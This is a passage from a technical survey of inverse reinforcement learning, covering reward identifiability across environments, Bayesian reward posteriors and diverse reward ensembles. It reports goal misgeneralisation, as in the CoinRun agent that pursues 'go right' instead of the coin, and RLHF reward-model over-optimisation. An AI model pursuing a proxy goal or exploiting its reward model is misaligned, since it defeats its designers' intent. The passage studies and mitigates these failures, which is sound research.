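|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Any that keep the same optimal policies in training | No | No |
| Training, plus A closed | Any that keep the same optimal policies in both | Yes | No |
| All possible dynamics | Positive scaling and shaping | Yes | No |
| All possible dynamics, with any added task reward | Constants, if rewards depend only on the state | Yes | Yes |

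So the behaviour space depends on which environments are in the set. If the set contains only the training environment, the distance misses H3. With all possible dynamics included, behaviour space becomes reward space with shaping and scale removed, and two hypotheses may count as different only because they lead to different behaviour in a world where robots teleport. Useful sets lie in between. For a delivery robot, the set should include closed doors and wet floors, because the robot will encounter both sooner or later.

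### Nearby environments and misleading pairs

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) also defines transfer relative to a set of dynamics. A learned reward function is $\varepsilon$-transferable to the set if, under every member, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy, as measured by the true reward.

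Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward function learned from one noisily rational expert can transfer to dynamics close enough to the original ones. This is partly at odds with Skalse and Abate's worst-case result for changes of dynamics. The conclusions differ partly because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards within fixed bounds, so a small change in the dynamics cannot expose an enormous potential. A designer who can justify such bounds has some protection against small changes in the dynamics.

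Learning a reward that transfers to any dynamics requires demonstrations from at least two environments that differ enough. The paper gives an example of two that differ too little. There are two states, and the expert receives 1 per step in the good one. The expert's actions have no effect in the first environment, and a single action has a slight effect in the second. The exact reversal of the true reward, which gives −1 in the good state, then explains the behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. This pair passes an older test based on the rank of a matrix, because even a slight effect would be enough with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. In a third environment, where the agent has real control over whether it stays in the good state, optimising the reversed reward loses about 4.8, while staying there for ever earns 10.

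The number of environments in a test set is therefore a poor guide to how many reward hypotheses the set can separate. Ten rooms in which the robot has no real choices separate fewer hypotheses than one room in which a closed door gives it a choice.

### What choosing the tasks buys

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the widest set in the table. A person has a fixed, unknown reward $\theta$ for each state, which covers things like courtesy to pedestrians. Each task adds a known reward $R$, such as one for parallel parking, and the person maximises $\theta+R$. Two candidates $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are behaviourally equivalent if $\theta+R$ and $\theta'+R$ have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every task reward $R$.

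Under this definition, two reward hypotheses are equivalent only if they differ by a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the tasks never end. To see why any other difference matters, suppose $\theta-\theta'$ is not constant, and let the task reward be $R=-\theta'$. Under $\theta'$, the total reward is zero in every state, so all policies are optimal. Under $\theta$, the total reward is $\theta-\theta'$, which is higher in some state $j$ than in some state $i$. In an environment where an agent at $i$ can either stay there or move to $j$ permanently, staying is optimal under $\theta'$ but not under $\theta$.

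Scaling fails this test because the task reward has fixed units, as the example of the parcel at B showed. Shaping is ruled out because a shaping term depends on both the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, so it can't be a reward for the state alone unless the potential is constant.

If the learner may choose the tasks, it can find $\theta$ quickly. Amin and colleagues set one state's reward to zero as a reference. In every other state, the person can either stay or go to the reference state. Staying shows that $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The learner then adjusts $R(s)$ to halve the remaining interval, in all states at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations locate each one to within 0.001, however many states there are. But a demonstration here means the person's behaviour from every starting state, so with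 1,000 states the person would have to show what they do from all 1,000, ten times over.

An earlier method by Amin and Singh does not need task rewards. It first finds the best and worst states by comparing states in pairs, then offers the person a choice between staying in a given state and a gamble between those two. The odds at which the person becomes indifferent give the state's value. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, though the overall scale stays unknown. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity representational unidentifiability, and they call ambiguity that further experiments could resolve experimental unidentifiability.

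The difference between using one environment and using several was large in their simulations. The agent lived in a ten-by-ten grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

Usually the world chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also let the tasks arrive in any order, even a hostile one, and count mistakes. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards, acts on its centre, and after each mistake discards the half that the demonstration has ruled out. With $d$ unknown state rewards, it makes at most

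$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, whatever the tasks are. That is about 1,570 for ten unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.01, so the guarantee is not much comfort if any one mistake could be serious. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the worst case.

This partly answers the objection that nobody knows where the agent will be used, because the bound doesn't depend on knowing that. It also supports the behavioural view, because if the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again without learning $\theta$. But the scheme depends on a person who checks each proposed policy and notices when it is bad.

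If the choice of environments is limited, some ambiguity about the reward may never be resolved. Villin and colleagues split the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part caused by features of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. They tested this on 1,000 unseen environments, after 100 demonstrations and with ten training environments of uneven variety available. The worst-case loss was 0.126 when the learner chose the environments, 0.196 when it took them in turn and 0.244 when it used only one. These were small simulated problems with 20 states, and the expert behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

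### CoinRun

The best-known example of two goals that agree in training comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and mostly ignored the coin. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

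The training reward was correct, so this was not a failure of reward learning, but the ambiguity is the same as between H1 and H3. "Reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, and the authors compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies under all training conditions but diverge badly elsewhere. A training method that could return any agent capable in training could then return one with the wrong goal.

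The agent might have learned either of two wrong goals, going right or going to the wall at the end, and ordinary levels could not distinguish them. In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. A single trained agent can thus contain two hypotheses that can be told apart only in an environment few people would think to include.

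Success rates can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. But the coin is often on the agent's way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5% of levels. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to reach coins anywhere. The training set needed only enough coin positions for the two goals to conflict.

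Which goal an agent learns from ambiguous training is hard to predict. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour rather than shape, going to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze containing two objects. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. An agent may therefore have consistent preferences about things its training did not constrain.

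### Finding the levels that separate two goals

In CoinRun the researchers knew which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for a training method that finds the revealing levels by itself. Given a true goal and a proxy goal, they call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy does badly by the true goal. With H1 as the true goal and H3 as the proxy, the robot's world is non-distinguishing while A is open and distinguishing once A closes.

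Ordinary training maximises the average return over levels, so rare distinguishing levels have little effect on it. If A is closed in 1% of training levels, a robot that follows H3 loses 8 in each of them, but only 0.08 on average out of a possible 9.98. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for returns between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues only the proxy can count as good enough if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

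Their alternative is minimax regret. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. For the robot that follows H3, the adversary would choose a level with A closed, where the regret is 8 instead of 0.08. The policy observes which level it is in, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any mixture of levels, including one in which A is always closed.

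They tested this in three maze games with a simulated mouse. In the first, the proxy for reaching the cheese was reaching the corner where the cheese usually lay. In the second, it was reaching a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests but might learn to hoard keys. Training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while most distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training, with further comparisons at 0% and 100%.

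Training on a fixed mixture produced the wrong goal in the corner and key games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The adversarial methods usually did better. In the corner game, all of them produced the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The most flexible adversary, which also edits levels to make similar ones, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, as long as it could calculate regret exactly.

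That condition is hard to meet because calculating regret requires the best possible return, which nobody knows outside such small games. The practical version instead used the highest return seen so far in the level. With this estimate, the flexible adversary did worse than the fixed mixture in the key game. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the estimated regret stayed too low for the adversary to favour those levels.

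The adversary must also be able to reach a distinguishing level. When the training mixture contained none, the methods failed unless the edits could create one. The method also assumes that the true reward is available in the levels it finds, but a reward learner doesn't have the true reward. A learner with several hypotheses could still run the same search for environments where the policy for one hypothesis has high regret under another. A search over robot worlds would find the closed door at A this way, but a person would still have to say whether B or C is better.

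## What a posterior over rewards should be uncertain about

Only a person can settle whether B or C is better, but the learner first has to detect its own uncertainty about the answer. A posterior over reward hypotheses should make that uncertainty obvious, but its overall width is a poor guide because much of it can come from differences that never affect a choice.

### What the likelihood leaves open

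Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gets from behaviour to rewards through a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under each reward hypothesis. Ramachandran and Amir assume a fixed policy that favours better actions exponentially, which makes the odds between two actions in the same state

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,R)}{P(b\mid s,R)}=\exp\Big(\alpha\big[Q^*(s,a,R)-Q^*(s,b,R)\big]\Big)$$

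Under H1, with $\alpha=1$, the demonstrator favours A over B by about 7.4 to 1. These odds depend only on the gap of 2 between their values. Values of (110, 108, 100) would give the same odds, so no number of trips can show whether A is worth 10 or 110. A learner can therefore be very unsure of each value and still be nearly certain of the gap. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) models the correlations between Q-values for this reason.

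Where the trips don't distinguish between rewards, the posterior depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior within fixed bounds if nothing else is known, and a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably have negligible rewards.

### Entropy depends on the coordinates

Entropy is the usual one-number summary of how uncertain a posterior is. For a continuous quantity, it changes when someone writes the same model in other coordinates. If $u=f(w)$ is another way of writing the weight $w$, with $f$ smooth and one-to-one, then

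$$h(u)=h(w)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log|f'(w)|\big]$$

Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars adds $\log 100\approx 4.6$ to a posterior's entropy for each weight. This shift is the same for all posteriors, so it preserves their ranking by entropy, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can reverse that ranking. Let $w$ be the amount by which B is better than C. One posterior spreads $w$ evenly between 1 and 2, and another spreads it evenly between 10 and 11.5. Their entropies are 0 and 0.41, so the second looks more uncertain. If the software stores $\log w$ instead, the entropies are −0.39 and −1.97, and the first looks more uncertain. Yet B is better than C throughout both posteriors, so neither leaves any uncertainty about where the robot should go when A closes.

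The expected fall in entropy from new evidence doesn't depend on the coordinates, so it is safer to use. However, it still includes information about differences that never affect a choice.

### Two weights, of which only the sum matters

Suppose A has a lift worth $w_1$ and a ramp worth $w_2$, while B has neither and is worth 0. A demonstrator who chooses between them goes to A with probability

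$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w_1+w_2)}}$$

Weights of (5, −2) and (1, 2) both give 95% when $\alpha=1$. Only the sum of the weights affects any choice, so trips carry no information about the difference between them.

If the two weights have independent normal priors, each with variance 1, then their sum and difference are also independent, each with variance 2. Evidence narrows the distribution of the sum but never changes that of the difference. The variance of each weight is a quarter of the variance of the sum plus a quarter of the variance of the difference, so it starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.5. A learner that keeps collecting trips until a weight's variance reaches 0.1 will never stop. With a prior variance of 10,000, the lower limit would be 5,000.

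Entropy misleads in the opposite direction. As the sum is known more precisely, the posterior narrows towards a line, which has no area, and its entropy falls without limit. Each tenfold narrowing lowers the entropy by another 2.3 nats, even when the sum is already certain to be positive and the robot's choice is settled.

The difference does matter if the robot may later have to choose between a building with only a lift and one with only a ramp. Even after unlimited trips to A, it could only guess which to choose. This uncertainty should count only if such buildings belong in the set of environments.

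### Learning rates for classes of weights

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same separation in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of features, with an agent that gets a bonus of strength $\beta$ for keeping its actions random. They measure errors in the weights using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that the learner minimises. In the lift-and-ramp example, the squared size of an error $(e_1,e_2)$ is

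$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}(e_1+e_2)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of going to A. An error of (5, −5) has size zero. They prove that two sets of weights produce the same distribution of paths exactly when the Hessian gives their difference a size of zero.

Their main theorem is that this squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated paths. If the dynamics are deterministic and some set of weights explains the expert exactly, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that every direction in weight space affects behaviour. If some don't, the analysis still applies once all weights that produce the same behaviour are treated as a single point. The example then has one dimension to learn instead of two.

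With enough data, this error is also within constant factors of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of paths, a standard measure of how easily the two can be told apart from observations. The error is therefore a distance between parameters that measures a difference in behaviour, at least for nearby weights and in the demonstrator's own environment. The theorem concerns a single best estimate, not a posterior, but it identifies the directions in which we can expect a posterior to narrow.

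### Adding up the mass in each class

A posterior over equivalence classes gives each class the total probability of its members:

$$P([R]\mid\text{data})=\sum_{R'\in[R]}P(R'\mid\text{data})$$

For continuous rewards, an integral replaces the sum. A posterior over optimal policies is built the same way. Each policy gets the total probability of the hypotheses under which it is optimal, with ties split by a stated rule. The table shows the result for the robot after ten trips to A, with equal prior probabilities for H1 to H4.

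| What to count | Probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | H2 60%, H1 20%, H3 20% | 1.37 |
| Classes that rank all policies alike | H1 with H2 80%, H3 20% | 0.72 |
| Optimal choice, all destinations open | A almost 100% | 0.00 |
| Optimal choice, A closed | B 80%, C 20% | 0.72 |

Nearly half of the uncertainty about the reward hypotheses is about whether to double the rewards. The rest is about B and C, and it disappears if A never closes.

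Merging reward functions before seeing the evidence can give different probabilities from merging them afterwards. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, merge reward functions that share the same optimal actions in every state by dropping one and adding its prior probability to the other before seeing any evidence. This is exact for their likelihood, which depends only on whether an action is optimal. Under the exponential likelihood, H1 and H2 predict different rates of mistakes, so their probabilities have to be added after the evidence. Dropping H2 and giving its prior probability to H1 would put H1 at 67% and H3 at 33% after the ten trips, instead of 80% and 20%.

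Sometimes a single reward function has to represent its class, for instance so that people can read it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to pick one, and notes that the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is a member of the class if the demonstrator is noisy in the way the model assumes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates a least-squares representative. Either choice gives the estimate a definite target, but we can be certain of the representative and still be uncertain about the true reward function.

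### Flat over parameters, lopsided over behaviour

The 80% for B in the table is suspicious, because all ten trips went to A and gave no comparison between B and C. The figure comes from the choice of hypotheses. Trips without mistakes favour hypotheses with large rewards, and only the class that ranks B above C includes a hypothesis with doubled values. Adding a doubled H3, with values of (20, 0, 16), would make the odds even.

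A flat prior over a continuous range has the same problem. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left and finish, or turn right and then choose one of two doors. Give each of the four actions an independent reward, spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a discount of 0.9. Turning right is then the better option with a probability of about 62%, because the robot can pick the better of the two doors. Each of the two policies that turn right gets 31% of the prior, and each of the two that turn left gets 19%. (A policy also specifies which door the robot would take if it were ever on the right.)

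In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that such imbalances exist for three common models of expert behaviour, and construct priors without them. For an expert who always acts optimally, they specify each reward function that makes a given policy optimal by the best possible return from each state and how far each action the policy doesn't take falls short of it. They spread the prior evenly over a box of these numbers, and adjust the box's size to cancel any stretching or shrinking when the numbers are converted into rewards. This gives every deterministic policy the same prior mass.

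Whether this is fairer is debatable. With a thousand doors on the right, the flat prior would give turning right a probability of about 85%, while Lazzati and Metelli's would keep it at 50%. Someone who thinks more options usually include a better one will prefer the flat prior. Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the expert, and they note that the balance may not hold if the environment changes.

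Their priors do give a simple formula for the average of all the reward functions consistent with the expert's policy. For an optimal expert, the average is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for everything else. The robot that has seen only trips to A would therefore value the destinations at (1, 0, 0), and when A closes it would be indifferent between B and C. That seems to reflect the evidence better than 80% for B. If the expert is noisy and the learner knows the exact frequency of each action, the average reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action. For an expert who follows H1 with $\alpha=1$, this gives (0, −2, −10), which is H1 with 10 subtracted from each reward.

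### Shaping cancels in an average, but scaling doesn't

A learner with several hypotheses still has to act. If it wants the highest expected return over the posterior, it can average the reward functions and optimise the result. Ramachandran and Amir prove this from the fact that the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards:

$$\sum_i p_i\,G_{R_i}(\pi)=G_{\bar R}(\pi),\qquad \bar R=\sum_i p_i R_i$$

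Now shape each hypothesis with a potential of its own, $\Phi_i$. The average becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\big(R_i+\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)\big)=\bar R+\gamma\bar\Phi(s')-\bar\Phi(s)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average potential. This is the old average with shaping added, so the same policies remain optimal. Next-state redistribution is harmless too, as long as the dynamics stay the same. A learner that maximises expected return can therefore ignore both.

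Rescaling $R_i$ by $c_i$, by contrast, turns the average into $\sum_i p_i c_i R_i$, which has the same effect as multiplying that hypothesis's probability by $c_i$. A factor common to all hypotheses does not affect the choice, but factors that differ between hypotheses can change it, as H1 and H4 show at equal weight.

| Hypotheses averaged | Average values of A, B, C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
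| H1 and H4 | 9, 9, 0 | A or B |
| H1 and doubled H4 | 13, 14, 0 | B |
| Doubled H1 and H4 | 14, 13, 0 | A |

The scale of a reward hypothesis can outweigh even strong evidence against it. If H1 has a probability of 90% and H4 has 10%, multiplying H4 by anything above 9 sends the robot to B.

We can ignore scale when comparing hypotheses, as with H1 and H2, but not when averaging them. A posterior over classes should record each class's average scale as well as its probability, because the average depends on both.

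### Where the scale comes from

If the noise level is known, mistakes in the demonstrations can in principle fix the reward's scale, but there may be no mistakes. If H1 is multiplied by an unknown factor with a flat prior from 0 to 100, and $\alpha=1$, then after ten faultless trips to A the likelihood is almost the same for every factor above about 3. The posterior mean is around 50, and would be around 500 if the prior went up to 1,000, so the prior's upper limit effectively determines how much H1 counts in the average.

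The alternative is to fix the scale of the rewards by convention. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) uses a temperature, and actions become more random as it rises. As with $\alpha$, behaviour alone cannot determine both the temperature and the scale of the rewards. The paper shifts the rewards in each state to average zero, which removes shaping, and then scales each reward function to length 1. H1 and H2 become the same reward function, with half the temperature for H2. The ten faultless trips then count as evidence of a careful demonstrator rather than of high stakes.

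This matters most when the data come from several demonstrators. Zhu and colleagues sort unlabelled paths by both reward function and temperature, so two individuals can share a reward function and differ only in how consistently they pursue it. In simulations, models with a single shared temperature typically predicted new paths less well, even when given extra reward functions to match the number of components. For 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks, their selection criterion favoured four reward functions and three temperatures.

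A convention for normalising rewards decides how much is at stake under each hypothesis, and two reasonable conventions can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot can go to A, B or C, whose values are (10, 0, 5) with probability 48% and (0, 10, 0) with probability 52%. If we divide each set of values by its range before averaging, the robot goes to B. If we instead subtract each set's mean and divide by the length of the resulting vector, as Zhu and colleagues do, it goes to A.

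### Rules based on regret

Switching from return to regret doesn't remove the problem by itself, because the best possible return under each hypothesis is fixed, so minimising average regret selects the same policy as maximising average return. Dividing each regret by the hypothesis's range does remove the effect of scale. With H1 and H4 weighted equally, going to A and going to B then each have an average normalised regret of 0.1, and they stay tied if the rewards in either hypothesis are doubled.

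The drawback is that normalising gives every hypothesis equal stakes. If one hypothesis has values of (9.99, 10, 9.99) and another has (10, 0, 0), the normalised rule treats going to A and going to B as equally good, even though going to A would lose at most 0.01 and going to B could lose 10. If the sizes of these values are meaningful, A is the better choice.

Regret has a second advantage for cautious rules, because even shaping can change which option has the highest worst-case return. With H1 and H4, the worst value is 8 for both A and B. A potential of −5 at the start adds 5 to all of H4's values, so maximizing the worst value then favours A. A potential of 5 subtracts 5 and favours B. The largest regret is 2 for either choice in all three cases, because the shift cancels.

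Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the posterior by the regret of the robot's intended policy. They draw reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's regret under each, and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, as the value at risk. After the ten trips to A, the value at risk of going to A is zero. When A closes, going to B has an 80% probability of no regret and a 20% probability of a total loss, so the 95th percentile is a total loss. The robot can then tell that it needs help when A is closed.

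Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the optimal return to make the threshold easier to interpret. This removes the dependence on scale but makes the result sensitive to shaping again. Under H1, going to B instead of A loses 2 out of 10, or 20%. A starting potential of −90 raises both returns by 90, so the same mistake loses 2%. Dividing by the range of returns avoids this.

### Computing a posterior by way of policies

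PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm for sampling a reward posterior, avoids solving for the optimal policy from scratch for each new candidate, which would be slow. It takes small random steps through reward space and keeps track of the current optimal policy. As long as that policy stays optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and easy to update. The algorithm re-solves the problem only when a step makes another policy better, and this usually takes only a few extra iterations. The share of samples with each optimal policy estimates the posterior over policies with little extra computation.

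In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) first infer a posterior over policies from the demonstrations, then weight each reward function by how close to optimal those policies are under it. This lets them put a prior on how close to optimal people are, instead of assuming an exponential model of how people choose actions. The method must also separate what each person wants for themselves from how much they care about others. If the learner observes only one group, shaping leaves each person's own rewards ambiguous, even if the learner knows how altruistic everyone is. Observing each person in two sufficiently different groups can reduce this ambiguity to a constant, because a change of partners works like a change of environment.

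Bajgar and colleagues put the posterior on optimal Q-values and derive the rewards from those, which takes one step instead of a full solution. They tested this method, QVIRL, on 100 random gridworlds with five short demonstrations in each. As the reference, they used ValueWalk, a slower sampler that targets the true posterior. They also tested AVRIL, an earlier method that models uncertainty about rewards but keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues had found that type of method unreliable for active learning.

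| Method | Distance from reference posterior over rewards | True reward inside 90% interval | Action disagreement with reference | Return (random 0, optimal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 89% | 0 | 75 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90% | 0.21 | 71 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52% | 0.25 | −22 |

The returns are measured under the true reward, for policies that optimise each method's average reward. AVRIL's action disagreement is only slightly larger than QVIRL's, yet its policy does worse than acting at random. So a posterior over policies, like a pair of policies, needs to be checked for how much the differing actions reduce the return.

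## Training ensembles whose members would act differently

An exact posterior is out of reach for large networks, so researchers usually train an ensemble instead. But separate training runs tend to pick up whatever is easiest to learn, and in the robot example five members could all turn out to be versions of H1. One remedy is to reward the members for disagreeing:

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_N}\;\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(r_i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i<j}d(r_i,r_j)$$

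Here $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures how badly a member explains the evidence, $d$ measures how much two members differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much misfit to accept for a given amount of disagreement. The measure $d$ can compare the members' weights, outputs or policies.

| What $d$ compares | Extra cost | What raises $d$ without a real difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small | Permuted units, rescaled layers, weights that don't affect the output |
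| Outputs on unlabelled inputs | A second batch of inputs at each step | Rescaling, shaping, disagreement about steps that no policy takes |
| Policies | A newly optimised policy for each member, again and again | Ties, near-ties, training noise |

### Pushing the weights apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, build their ensemble with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a language model's weights and gives each member $n$ a small correction, the product $B_nA_n$ of two thin matrices. To make the members differ, they stack all the $A_n$ into one matrix $A$ and reward a high value of

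$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the singular values of $A$, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if all the rows are multiples of one another, and it is largest when the rows are orthogonal and equally long.

The method trains only 1.25% as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model has, although computing the ratio takes some time. The ratio doesn't include $B_n$, so the term can keep the rows of $A_n$ from becoming alike but can't ensure that the members score anything differently. For example, suppose five members have eight rows each, with 4,096 entries per row. $A_n$ starts with random values, and random rows of that length are almost at right angles, so the ratio is within 1% of its maximum before training starts. But every correction is still zero at that point, because $B_n$ starts at zero.

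The fit term also has a weakness, because Zhai and colleagues apply it to the members' average score. Adding any function to one member and subtracting it from another leaves the average unchanged, so fitting the evidence does little to keep individual members plausible.

The gains in accuracy were small. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a single reward model predicted 68.5% of held-out human preferences, a plain LoRA ensemble 71.0% and the diverse ensemble 72.0%. On a much smaller model, both ensembles scored 69.7%. The diversity term had a clearer effect on disagreement among the members, which serves as the warning signal. As a policy moved away from its starting point, disagreement rose gradually in the diverse ensemble, while in the plain ensemble it rose sharply early on and then no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

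Training a policy to maximise the diverse ensemble's average score still led to over-optimisation, in which a reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. In the summarisation task, this no longer happened when Zhai and colleagues also penalised answers on which the members disagreed.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled inputs

Comparing outputs removes the problem of permuted units. Two methods from 2022, both developed for classifiers, set the pattern.

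Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of training photos that show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would be perfect on these photos. A second, unlabelled set includes cows on sand. The method then works as follows:

1. Build one network with several output heads, each a separate classifier.
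2. Train every head to label the training photos correctly.
3. Run the heads on the unlabelled photos, and reduce the mutual information between each pair of heads, which is how much one head's answers reveal about the other's.
4. Keep each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix. Otherwise a head could reach zero mutual information by giving every photo the same label.
5. Ask for the labels of the few photos on which the heads differ most, and keep the most accurate head.

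Mutual information is a better target than disagreement, because a head can disagree with another on every photo by copying its answers and reversing them. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the animal and background classifiers share 0 bits of information. An exact copy and a reversed copy each share 1 bit with the original.

A reward function that matches another on the training data but reverses beyond it would make an agent behave differently, so it adds real behavioural diversity. But it is a poor hypothesis, because people's values seldom flip exactly where the data run out.

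Each training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photos whose backgrounds predicted the label perfectly in training. On the hardest group of test photos, the better of two heads was 82.4% accurate. The better of two independently trained networks, chosen by the same method, was 36.0% accurate.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the members one at a time, because training them together was unstable. The first learns in the usual way. The second has to fit the same training data, and also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs:

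$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the first of two classes. The penalty is 1.71 if both are 0.9, and it falls to 0.20 if $p_2$ is 0.1 while $p_1$ stays at 0.9.

The argument for this penalty is about the worst case. If some model is right on both the training data and the new data, the first model's error on the new data can't exceed its disagreement there with the model that disagrees with it most while still fitting the training data. Training the second model is meant to find that model.

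The unlabelled inputs have to include examples where features that go together in training appear separately. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple two-feature case, that if the first model uses only colour, the second will use only shape, provided that the unlabelled data contain the missing combinations. In an experiment with digits whose colour revealed the label in training, an ordinarily trained model was 12.3% accurate once the colours were random, while the better of their two models reached 90.2%. On pictures of cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was 73.3% when the unlabelled set contained cars and trucks and 58.0% when it contained only other objects.

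The method fails if the two datasets are easy to tell apart, because the second model can then copy the first model's outputs on anything that looks like training data and reverse them on everything else.

We can apply either method to reward functions by replacing the unlabelled photos with pairs of clips that nobody has compared, and the class probabilities with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Rescaling a reward function then counts as disagreement, since the probability of preferring A to B is 88% under H1 and 98% under H2. Comparing only which clip each member scores higher removes the effect of scale. Shaping can still reverse the order of two short clips that end in different states, and the clips may show steps that no sensible policy would take.

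### Disagreeing through policies

We could instead set $d$ to the normalised regret between the members' optimal policies. Then $d$ would be zero between H1 and H2, since H2 only doubles H1's values. But every update to a reward function requires computing a new optimal policy, and the regret provides very little gradient for training. Raising H1's value for B from 8 to 9 doesn't change the robot's choice, but the choice flips when the value passes 10. Letting the robot choose at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the gap between two values, would smooth the jump. But H1 and H2 would then differ again, because doubling the rewards doubles the gaps.

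Policy-level diversity terms are more common where several policies explore for a single reward function. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, train a leader and several followers on simulated robots. A separate network predicts which policy produced each state and action, and a policy earns a bonus for being recognisable. A policy could earn this bonus with a harmless habit, such as always passing an obstacle on the left. A reward ensemble using the same bonus would therefore need a check on whether the difference in behaviour reduces reward.

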